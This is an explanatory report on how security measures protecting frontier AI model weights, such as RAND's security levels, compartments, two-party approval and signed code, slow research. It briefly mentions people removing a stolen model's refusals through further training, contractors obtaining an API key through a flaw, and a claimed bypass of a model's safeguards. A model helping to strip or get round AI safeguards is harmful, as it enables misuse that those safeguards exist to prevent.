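# How Restricting Access to Frontier Model Weights Slows AI Research

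## What researchers do with model weights and what security restricts

AI companies protect their most capable models by limiting who can access the model weights, the file of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of that file can run the model. The limits also apply to the company's own researchers, who need the weights to test a model, train it further and find out why it behaves as it does. Waiting for approvals and working without tools they cannot install slows their work. How much research does a company lose by restricting access to its weights, and is that loss the reason security lags behind the threat?

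A language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). The model's weights are the stored numbers it uses in these calculations. They start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to improve the model's predictions on an enormous amount of text. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, take up terabytes.

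Most of what the company paid for ends up in that file. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture (how the layers fit together), but that is a much smaller secret, many employees have to know it, and the structure of the weights may reveal some of it. Copying a terabyte over a ten-gigabit link, which is ordinary inside a data centre, takes about thirteen minutes.

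Theft also ends the company's control over what people do with the model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, says that a thief runs the model privately, so nobody monitors the requests, and that a little further training removes its built-in refusals. Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation arrives. Nevo thought the loss of value mattered for competition between countries, though even there a theft might be worth years of progress. It matters much less for misuse, because a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after a better one exists.

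Unauthorized use of a model is a smaller loss than theft of its weights, because the developer can still cut off access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending a model inputs and receiving its outputs. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of an outside tip in April 2026, which it could not have done if the contractors had copied the weights.

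### Which tasks need the weights themselves

All AI research that runs a model uses its weights, but researchers can do some of this work just by sending inputs and receiving outputs. Security decisions depend on whether a researcher also needs direct weight access, which is the ability to read or copy the weights.

Sampling and most evaluation need only a model's inputs and outputs, which any customer of an AI company already works with. Sampling means giving the model prompts and reading its answers. In an evaluation, a researcher scores the answers to a large set of test questions, sometimes along with the probabilities the model gave each token.

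Training is less clear-cut, because it changes the weights but doesn't require the researcher to see them. In fine-tuning, a researcher trains a finished model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards the good attempts, and training makes those more likely. RAND sketched an arrangement with two interfaces in which the weights can stay on the server throughout. Through the first, a researcher submits the lists of numbers that represent the input, and the server runs the model forward and returns the last layer's output. The researcher calculates how that output should change and submits the result, a set of numbers called gradients, through the second interface. The server then carries the correction backwards through the model.

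Such an interface has to be hard to abuse, which rules out many useful ones. If a function returns a single weight, someone could copy the whole file by calling it a few trillion times. RAND warned that an engineer could also extract the weights from code that runs the model with any loss function (the formula that measures how wrong an output is) and reports the loss. Trying new loss functions is a normal part of training research, but the approved interface may not allow them. A researcher whose idea is blocked has to wait for the security team or do something else.

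Interpretability research, which tries to work out which internal computations produce a model's behaviour, is the hardest work to accommodate under restrictions on weight access. RAND noted that popular software for interpretability and debugging gives its users full access to the weights, and so fits none of the restricted arrangements that RAND proposed. But Nevo called the claim that the research itself needs full access contested, even for the kinds of interpretability work that supposedly read the weights most heavily. In debugging a training run, logs and summary statistics are enough to diagnose many faults, but an engineer tracing a corrupted value may have to open a saved copy of the half-trained model.

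| Task | What the researcher does | Direct weight access? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Sends prompts and reads answers | No |
| Evaluation | Scores answers to a set of tests | No, though some tests use token probabilities |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on chosen examples | Not for standard methods; possibly for new ones |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards good attempts so that they become more likely | Not for standard methods; possibly for new ones |
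| Interpretability | Examines the computations inside the model | Usually, with existing tools; the underlying need is in dispute |
| Debugging a training run | Looks for the cause of a fault during training | Sometimes |

RAND proposed two alternatives for work that does not fit an approved interface. Researchers could run any code on a server that limits how much data it outputs. Or they could work freely with the weights in a secured room, on an isolated network with no connection to the internet or ordinary office systems, but take no data out. Both would allow flexible research but would require new infrastructure or a walk to another building. Some employees had complained to Nevo's team about the prospect of working only through predefined code.

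RAND's requirements for research environments cover work on large trained models but not experiments on small ones, where researchers can try many ideas first. Restrictions on large models could still affect many people's work. Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. Nevo accepted that the companies did, in some sense, need hundreds of model developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers to have access, and called the conflict between this need and security "a very painful tradeoff".

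### RAND's five security levels

How much a company must restrict researchers' access to its weights depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND's team interviewed some thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, listed 38 ways to get at a company's weights, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. The team then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and listed the measures a company would probably need to reach each level.

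SL1 should stop amateurs. It requires only ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login, encryption, and a record of who opened what. SL2 should stop most professional hackers who strike opportunistically or make a moderate effort. At this level, the company keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and logs every sensitive interaction. Most researchers would hardly notice these restrictions, because the whole relevant development team can still have access and can copy the weights to other internal servers that have the same protections.

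Researchers' daily work changes at SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. Insiders already have logins, so the measures have to restrict people the company trusts. The company keeps the weights in a few central places, and researchers can no longer copy them. They reach the weights through one of the restricted arrangements described above. At least two people must approve a change to sensitive code. Security staff must review sensitive actions in advance, which RAND conceded "may introduce a significant delay". The company also samples and checks what passes in and out, and it extensively screens employees with access every six months.

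Security level 4 (SL4) should stop the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, which the top cyber nations can run more than 100 times a year. The company moves the weights to physically separate equipment, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it over any connection. Once confidential computing is ready, the company also adopts it, so that chips decrypt the weights only inside a protected zone. RAND wrote that SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below it.

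SL5 is meant to stop the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Outside production use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, and nobody may approach the machines unsupervised. RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where each layer should hold even if all the others have failed. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

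These lists are expert judgement, and RAND presented them as a rough benchmark, not a formal standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. At higher levels, they disagreed about both the benefits and the drawbacks of the strictest measures, and most of all about measures they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some thought limits on outgoing data would be highly effective and cause little disruption, while others thought they would be useless and crippling. The most extreme views were that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker and that no system could seriously hinder a top state.

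*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft, is dated March 2026 and was posted on the preprint server arXiv in May. The task force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. Its acknowledgments list security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, but this does not mean they endorse it.

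Thiergart and colleagues say they want to maintain the speed of innovation, and they invite proposals that achieve both security and operational effectiveness. They list training, fine-tuning, interpretability and inference (running the model) as work that requires direct weight access. This list is longer than the table above would suggest because it covers systems. A machine that answers prompts must hold the weights, so it belongs in a weight enclave, the most restricted part of the network, even if the person sending the prompts has no direct access to the weights.

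### Where the companies stand

The latest estimate comes from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that two unnamed people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both below SL3. Faisal also quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, as saying that neither fully meets SL3.

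Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair criticism of the method, but it doesn't show that the true security level is higher, and Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 suggests that it is not. Faisal writes that the company excluded sophisticated insiders, and states that combine previously unknown software flaws, from the scope of its current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer is secure against such attackers. Since RAND's SL3 covers insiders, a rating of "just below" seems about right.

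Other estimates are similar but rest on even thinner evidence. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, rates frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. Thiergart's personal estimate in *Security* (May 2025) was that most were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. Thiergart also mentioned that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2. In a later post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, the watchdog project AI Lab Watch guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and accepted Google DeepMind's statement that it had reached SL2. It found it very implausible that xAI was safe from motivated non-state attackers, as the company claimed.

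According to anonymous sources, an outside assessment and several informed guesses, the leading companies are somewhere between SL2 and SL3. None of these sources rates a named company at SL4. This evidence falls short of a measurement, but if it is right, researchers at these companies have felt some of the friction that SL3 brings and little of what SL4 and SL5 would add. Any estimate of how much those two levels would slow research is therefore mostly a forecast.

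Four kinds of security measures affect researchers' daily work. A company can restrict who has access to the weights and to algorithmic secrets (the unpublished knowledge of how to train better models). It can require someone else to approve an action or a piece of code before it runs. It can monitor people while they work. And it can build a network that allows only certain programs in and limits how much data can leave, regardless of who is using it.

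## Limiting who can use the weights and who knows about the work

In a company without access limits, anyone who can log in can open almost any project. To change that, the security team blocks everyone from sensitive projects by default, then grants permissions by role. For example, an engineer who keeps the models running may restart the machines that hold the weights, while a researcher who builds evaluations may only send prompts. Anyone who needs more access has to ask the project's owner, and the extra permission expires after a few hours or when the task ends. An intruder who steals an employee's login can then open only what that employee could open at that moment.

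Suppose an evaluation researcher gets oddly low scores from a new model and suspects that converting the weights to a more compact number format damaged them. With direct access to the weights, the researcher could compare the original and converted files the same afternoon. Without it, the researcher has to request permission and wait, or ask one of the few people with access to make the comparison. Those people have their own experiments to run and get similar requests from everyone else, so the wait grows as fewer people have access. If the permission lapses before the researcher finds the fault, the researcher has to request it and wait again. Each delay adds to the iteration time, the time from one experiment to the next.

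Besides making people wait, these restrictions keep them from helping each other. A bug can go unnoticed for weeks because the one person who would have recognised it works on another project and never sees the code. Two teams can spend computing time on the same failed idea because neither is allowed to read the other's results. A team that finds a better way to clean training data may never learn that another team needed it. A company can work out waiting times from its request logs, but it has no record of the suggestions people would have made if they had known about the work.

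A company can restrict who uses the weights, who knows about the work, or both. Restricting the weights causes most of the waiting and queues, while restricting knowledge causes most of the missed bugs, repeated experiments and results that don't reach the people who could use them. Companies restrict knowledge by dividing research into compartments, which are projects whose details are open only to named people who need them.

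### Guarding weights and guarding ideas

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued that companies should concentrate on protecting the weights. He was answering people who think AI companies cannot keep out sophisticated state attackers, or could do so only by slowing research so much that it isn't worth the effort.

The argument for restricting access is partly that the weights are far too large for anyone to memorise, and that engineers can limit how fast data leaves a data centre. (Brundage imagines someone writing down one number a second. A trillion numbers would take about 32,000 years, not the hundreds of thousands that Brundage gives, but that is still far too long to be practical.) The argument also relies on the claim that almost all uses of a model, even by the company's own researchers, don't require direct access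 to the weights. Brundage compares weights to the private keys behind secure websites, which billions of people depend on every day but hardly anyone needs to access directly. A company could therefore take direct access away from most of its staff without affecting most of their work.

Algorithmic secrets are much harder to contain. An employee can memorize one and pass it on in a sentence or two. To prevent that, a company has to restrict who talks to whom, and Brundage thinks AI research depends on conversation and access in a way that maintaining a decades-old weapon system does not. Compartmentalizing the work puts fewer "eyeballs" on each problem and, taken far enough, could destroy the lead it is supposed to protect. Brundage would still guard some secrets for a time, but expects that guarding a large fraction of them would do more harm than good. A thief also needs computing hardware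 to turn a secret into a better model, and governments can control hardware more easily than ideas.

"Almost all uses" is Brundage's judgement, and the essay gives no count. It seems right for most daily work, but the exceptions, such as interpretability and new training methods, may contribute more to a company's progress than their share of total use suggests. The saving also depends on interfaces good enough that researchers don't miss the access they lose. Brundage proposed that governments and philanthropists pay for open-source designs that let employees sample from and fine-tune models without being able to remove the weights, which suggests that ready-made tools were not available.

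### RAND's levels for algorithmic secrets

In July 2026, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to its report on weights. The companion describes what it would take to protect algorithmic secrets ("insights") from the same five classes of attacker. It uses a separate scale, ISL1 to ISL5, and each level assumes that the company also protects the underlying models appropriately.

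They agree with Brundage that protecting secrets restricts everyone's work more than protecting weights does, because secrets are spread across people, conversations and documents rather than held in one file. They expect a sharper conflict with productivity at the top levels. One of their examples is a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its secrets only at level 2, which is close to what Brundage recommends.

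Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give more weight than Brundage does to what a thief gains from an idea. A stolen training method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, though it can be used at once. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a few good secrets could be worth years of progress. Like Brundage, they add that the thief needs chips, data and engineers to benefit. They leave each company to decide which secrets deserve protection.

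| Level | Main changes for researchers | Expected effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Ordinary login and device security; no compartments | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Access by role; teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and separate confidentiality agreements; temporary access to sensitive systems; no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
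| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people needed for the most sensitive material; remote work only from approved places; reviews of publications | Likely to reshape how the company operates |
| ISL5 | No remote work on secrets; staff of the most sensitive compartments work in only one; travel limits; possibly housing on site | Security comes before convenience, even during an outage |

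The report follows one question through all of these levels in an extended example. At a fictional company, one team has a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors' recipes. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data, because her team is deciding what to collect next. With almost no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1, she opens the other team's files herself.

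At ISL2, Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the other team's lead, who sends back a summary. At ISL3, the owner of the compartment must authorise the exchange, and a researcher inside it writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The summary goes through a logged channel, where monitoring software raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At ISL4, two people must approve the exchange, and software tags any document Dr. Chen writes using the summary so that the sharing restrictions also apply to it.

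By ISL5, a researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who may not see technical content. Two researchers then write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it over on removable media.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tell this story to show how little an attacker would get at each level, and they don't say how long each step would take. But the story also shows what the researcher loses. From ISL2 onwards, someone else decides what Dr. Chen needs to know, and that person doesn't know her data as well as she does. If the summary omits something important, she may not notice, and if she does, her follow-up question has to go through the same people again. She also can't spot a mistake in the recipe, which is the loss Brundage had in mind. The report concedes that confining people to one compartment is particularly hard in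 AI, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

Compartments also restrict the software that researchers use. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one project's methods to someone on another, so a company has to compartmentalize its assistants' access as well as its staff's. At ISL4, the company would allow only assistants that run locally. An assistant confined to one compartment can't tell its user that another team has already written the same function.

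These judgements about productivity draw on a workshop with twenty experts and on follow-up interviews. Most participants came from security and intelligence work, and only one had expertise in AI research. The group was well placed to judge how spies steal ideas, but less able to judge how much a research team loses when conversations don't happen.

In RAND's earlier work on weights, experts disputed whether the strictest measures worked and how much harm they did. Here, the experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense mostly agreed that strong protection would require that expense. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth it.

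### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI is the best-documented case of a frontier company restricting knowledge as well as weights. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing several unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had overhauled its internal security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises the changes. OpenAI had begun developing projects in compartments it called "tents", and only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. Staff had to scan their fingerprints to enter sensitive labs. Internal systems had no internet connection by default, and according to The Decoder each exception needed explicit approval, a rule meant to keep the weights from leaking.

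These measures delay research by very different amounts. A fingerprint scan takes seconds. A blocked connection matters when a researcher needs to download software, and the delay then depends on how quickly someone approves it. The tents limited who could work together. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* recounts that while OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, under the codename Strawberry, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. An uncleared researcher with a relevant idea could not raise it over lunch, and might not have known the project existed.

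One person told the *Financial Times*, "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing." The same person said OpenAI had since begun giving more people access to the parts they needed but not the rest. SiliconANGLE reports that the tents made it harder for teams to collaborate and slowed development.

One anonymous remark and a general description are thin evidence of the size of the loss, but they help explain its cause. If access to a tent is all-or-nothing, whoever runs it must either keep out a colleague who needs one result or let that colleague see everything, which also weakens security. Narrower permissions avoid this choice, so part of the frustration among OpenAI's staff came from a crude first design rather than from compartments themselves. OpenAI finished o1 under these rules, but nobody outside the company can say whether it would have finished sooner without them.

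Tents also probably don't address the threat that led OpenAI to adopt them sooner. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* quotes the opening of the *Financial Times* article, which says that OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation requires only a customer's access, so keeping every project in a tent would not prevent it. Tents do help against spies and departing staff. OpenAI also told the newspaper that no single incident had prompted the changes.

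OpenAI still enforces its rules on sensitive information. In October 2026, it parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Such departures deprive the lab of researchers, and they probably make the remaining staff more careful about what they discuss with colleagues.

Anthropic appears to share some sensitive material more widely. In a 2026 risk report, it removed passages from the public version that could help people misuse its models or would reveal commercial secrets, but shared the full text broadly with its technical employees. It accepted a greater chance of a leak so that more employees could read its analysis of its models' risks, though it may well guard its training methods more closely.

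### Nationality and clearances

A company that limits access to people who need it can choose those people for their skills. A government may also require the company to choose by nationality, and many of the researchers who build frontier models in the United States are not US citizens.

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, placing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls that covered everyone abroad and all foreign persons in the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An official told Axios that another company had claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. The order also applied to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that evening. By 1 July the department had lifted the controls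 and Anthropic had restored access, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

The order affected fewer staff than early rumours suggested. It didn't apply to Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher at Anthropic, despite claims that it had locked him out. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* explains that Karpathy has a green card, and US export law treats permanent residents as US persons. The order did affect people on temporary visas. Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* cites government data showing that officials approved 219 people for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, to work at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That number doesn't show what share of researchers the order affected, because it includes staff outside research and people who have since left or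 become permanent residents, and omits anyone on another kind of visa.

The June order barred foreign persons from the models altogether, so they could not even run evaluations through an interface, as other researchers without direct weight access can. Brundage's distinction between using a model and holding its weights therefore does not help with a rule like this one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that such controls can apply to employees who use a model only indirectly, such as when an internal tool or an AI agent passes their requests to it. To comply, a company would have to check the nationality of whoever started each task, including tasks that one program hands to another.

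A general requirement for security clearances would exclude even more people. The US government normally grants clearances, which permit access to classified information, only to citizens, so a green card would not be enough. Brundage calls it unworkable to require clearances for everyone at the frontier companies, because non-citizens are critical to how those companies function. RAND's narrower proposal, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, would limit certain secrets at ISL5 to people cleared by a single country or vetted in an equivalent way, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. But the people who need a company's most valuable secrets are often the ones who discovered them, and some of them are foreign. The company would have to take those researchers off their own work, even though they would still know what they had found.

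Excluding people can also create security problems. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Kahn quotes, predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to return to China. Nobody has shown that they did, but any who left would have taken their knowledge of training models with them. RAND's experts judged that even the least capable attackers could obtain secrets through former employees.

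Other industries have found a compromise. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under this rule for decades, according to Just Security, an online law journal. They write technology control plans, which set out who may use which technology and under what conditions, along with measures such as screening, training and physical security. Most employees keep the access their work requires, and the company seeks a licence or adds other controls only in the few cases that need them. The journal's contributors argue that frontier AI companies should do the same. Anthropic, which received the June order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, would have had little time to prepare such a plan.

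## Requiring a second person's approval and reviewed code

Anyone a company trusts with its model weights could steal them, or lose a login to someone who will. The company could reduce this risk by giving fewer people access, but in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Nick Joseph of Anthropic cites limiting access to one person as an example of an extreme productivity tradeoff. Two-party authorization lets the group stay larger because a second authorized person must approve each action before it goes ahead.

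The rule covers actions that could expose the weights or weaken their protection, such as copying them to another machine. Changing permissions also needs approval, since an intruder who could do it alone could give themselves access. Running new code with access to the weights needs approval too, because a program that can read them to run the model can also write them somewhere else. Sending a prompt through an approved interface normally doesn't need a second person's approval.

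Anthropic described its two-person approval process in May 2025, when it tightened security for the release of Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the weights logs in with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic had said that it wanted to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights. *Activating ASL3 protections* lists two-party authorization among the practices Anthropic copied from other security-conscious organisations.

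Software can enforce the rule in two ways. In an approval workflow, the access system holds a request until a second person with the right role approves it, then issues a temporary credential. With split-knowledge cryptography, two people each hold part of a secret key, and the machine can't decrypt the weights until both supply their parts. A workflow is easier to run, but an administrator who can edit its rules can switch it off. The data-storage company Snowflake prevents this for its customers by also requiring approval for changes to the rules. According to Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, the same requirement applies to changes to the single sign-on system, because whoever controls logins can pose as an approver.

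The draft standard for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues allows either method, but at least one of the two people must be a custodian, someone whose job is at the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels. Thiergart and colleagues argue that private companies can't vet staff well enough to trust anyone alone against the most capable states. Approval from a colleague at the next desk therefore usually wouldn't be enough for a researcher. Requests could easily queue, because there would probably be few custodians and they would also have to escort everyone else who enters the secured areas.

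### From a change in the code to a signed program

Approving a person's access does little good if that person can then run any program. Companies therefore also require code to be reviewed and given a cryptographic signature, and the protected machines will not run code without one.

A researcher writes a change and runs automated tests on it. Another engineer reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections. A build system that neither of them can tamper with then compiles the approved code into a program, computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the program) and signs the hash with a secret key. When someone tries to deploy the program, the protected machine recomputes the hash and checks the signature. Altering a single character changes the hash, so even a one-line fix must repeat the whole sequence.

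Google has enforced a system like this across its data centres. Borg, the software that schedules programs on Google's machines, checks each program before giving it the credentials to reach sensitive data, according to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (last updated in May 2024). The check can block a program even when the employee launching it has every other permission. Google Cloud says Borg launches more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week, so the automatic check can't take long.

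In *Deploying Code*, a chapter of a 2020 book by Google engineers, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues describe a delay in checking whether programs met the policy. The check was supposed to take less than 100 milliseconds, but it took several orders of magnitude too long for some empty files. The system looked up each file's history by its fingerprint, and millions of builds had produced identical empty files. A user whose program failed the check was told only that none of 497,129 records met the policy. Spradlin and colleagues warn that faults in these controls can be a significant risk to engineers' productivity, and they advise introducing the controls one at a time.

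Google's default rules also cover settings, so an engineer can't change a value typed in at launch without review. That suits a web service, whose settings should rarely change. But in AI research, changing a setting can be the whole experiment, as when a researcher raises the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and runs the program again. Google acknowledges that iterative development of machine-learning code, which is much of what AI researchers do, does not lend itself to human review before deployment. It uses alternative controls for that work but doesn't describe them.

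### No interactive coding beside the weights

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes no such exception inside weight enclaves, the most restricted part of the isolated network, where it bans interactive coding. All code must be tested and signed before it enters. The AI chips would reject any unsigned code, including the small programs that carry out single operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers.

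Interactive coding means typing a command and using the result to decide what to type next. Engineers do much of their debugging this way. If a model starts producing nonsense partway through training, an engineer might print the values coming out of layer 40, see that they are already corrupted, check layer 20, find nothing wrong there and then try layer 30. Ten such checks take twenty minutes at two minutes each, but more than a working day if each one needs a newly signed program and the signing sequence takes an hour.

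A careful engineer would instead write one program that records statistics from every layer, and have it signed once. This works for familiar faults, but for an unfamiliar one the engineer has to guess in advance which statistics will reveal it, and a wrong guess means another review.

Interpretability researchers are affected more, because they often don't know what they are looking for. They might notice that a group of internal values becomes active when the model gives a false answer, suppress those values to see whether the answer changes, and use the result to choose which group to examine next. A signed tool could accept the layer, the values and the change as inputs, so researchers could test a new question without new code. But Thiergart and colleagues worry that someone could combine individually authorized operations to extract data. They suggest having the chip enforce an approved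 order of operations, or allowing only large, pre-verified bundles of operations. Either would give researchers less freedom to choose each step based on the last result. They say it is an open question whether such mechanisms are feasible for interpretability, training, fine-tuning and inference.

The draft sets much looser rules outside the enclaves. On the rest of the isolated network, code that hasn't passed full human review can run on confined machines with limited privileges. Thiergart and colleagues mainly intend this for AI models that write and run their own research experiments, but people could also prototype there with less sensitive models and bring only finished code to the enclave. A researcher loses little by doing this if a small model shows the same behaviour as the large one, but a fault that appears only at full scale has to be found in the enclave with the full-scale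 weights, where the code for every attempt must be signed.

### A simple model of the delay

The time lost depends on how often researchers need approval and how long they wait for it. For a researcher who runs one experiment after another,

Iterations per day = T / (r + p × a)

where T is the working time in a day, r is the time an iteration takes without any approval, p is the share of runs that need approval, and a is the average wait. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements.

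In an eight-hour day (T = 480 minutes) with one-hour iterations (r = 60) and an average approval wait of an hour (a = 60), a researcher who needs no approvals completes 8 iterations. If one run in ten needs approval, the average iteration takes 66 minutes and the researcher completes about 7.3, a loss of 9%. If every run needs approval, the researcher completes 4, a loss of 50%.

| Case | r (minutes) | p | a (minutes) | Iterations per day | Loss |
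|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approvals | 60 | 0% | – | 8 | – |
| One run in ten needs approval | 60 | 10% | 60 | 7.3 | 9% |
| Every run needs approval | 60 | 100% | 60 | 4 | 50% |
| Every run, with a half-day wait | 60 | 100% | 240 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Every run, with an approver on call | 60 | 100% | 10 | 6.9 | 14% |
| Templates cover four runs in five | 60 | 20% | 60 | 6.7 | 17% |
| Templates and an approver on call | 60 | 20% | 10 | 7.7 | 3% |
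| Five-minute checks, every one approved | 5 | 100% | 60 | 7.4 | 92% |

A pre-approved template is a program that reviewers sign once, after which researchers may change its settings within agreed limits. This lowers p. An on-call approver, assigned to answer requests promptly during a shift, lowers a. Together, they cut the loss in this example from 50% to 3%, so I expect the design of an approval system to matter more than whether a company has one.

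Waiting for approval slows short experiments the most. An hour's wait makes up 11% of the total time for an eight-hour run, but 92% for a five-minute check. A rule that barely affects people who launch long training runs can therefore severely slow a colleague who is debugging one of them. It would also greatly slow AI agents that finish experiments faster than people can approve them.

Researchers can recover some of the lost output by working in parallel. If each run and each wait for approval takes an hour, a researcher with two ideas worth testing can run one experiment while the other waits, and complete eight iterations a day again. But each experiment still advances only four times a day, so working in parallel doesn't speed up research on a question where every step depends on the last result.

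The average wait can also be misleading. If nine requests in ten are answered in five minutes and the tenth takes four hours, the average is 28.5 minutes, and most of that comes from the one slow request. Having an approver on call at night may then help more than speeding up approvals during the day. The formula also leaves out the approver's time. A colleague who spends ten minutes on each of four requests loses forty minutes of research time. Some researchers will also drop small experiments that don't seem worth a request, and those won't appear in any request log.

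### What is known about real waits

Anthropic does not say how many requests for access to its weights it receives or how long they take. It says that its new rules for changing code, which include extra reviews and mandatory signatures, work "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". This is encouraging, but it covers changes to shared code, not requests to use the weights, and Anthropic gives no figure. Anthropic was also still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some employees may have kept working at the same speed because the rules did not yet fully apply to them.

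Spradlin and colleagues note that builds in ordinary software engineering often take minutes or hours. Research code has the same delay wherever a change requires a long rebuild, even if the reviewer responds immediately. They also cite a 2018 case study of code review at Google as evidence of review's benefits, such as fewer mistakes and more shared knowledge.

Waiting times for code review apply less well to research. A software engineer waiting for a review can usually start on another change, whereas a researcher may need the result to know what to try next. Catching a mistake early is also more likely to justify the wait in code that a company will keep for years than in an experiment's code, which a researcher may run once and throw away. However, an approver who only has to judge a short justification for temporary access could answer much faster than someone reading a long code change.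 Review times are therefore a better guide to the delay from signed code than to the delay from two-party authorization.

The British bank Monzo (2023) shows how a company can keep p low. Its routine infrastructure changes go through an automated pipeline after other engineers have reviewed them. Two engineers temporarily raise their privileges together only when no automated process exists, often during an incident. Monzo says this lets engineers move quickly and securely. Google similarly wants to replace direct human access to its production systems with tools that make predictable changes. Both companies can automate most of the work because they know in advance what it will be. Researchers constantly face tasks that have no automated process, so a laboratory that copied Monzo's rule would need the second person far more often.

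Emergency overrides rarely help researchers avoid these requirements, because being in a hurry doesn't count as an emergency. During an outage, Google lets engineers run unreviewed code if they give a justification, and the system notifies both the central security team and the team responsible for the service. Spradlin and colleagues insist that such overrides stay rare, because auditors can't pick out an attack among hundreds of legitimate exceptions.

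### When approval becomes a formality

Approving a request without understanding it, which Spradlin and colleagues call rubber-stamping, takes up everyone's time and adds little security. They say that to avoid this, a reviewer must understand the details and implications of a change or ask its author to explain them.

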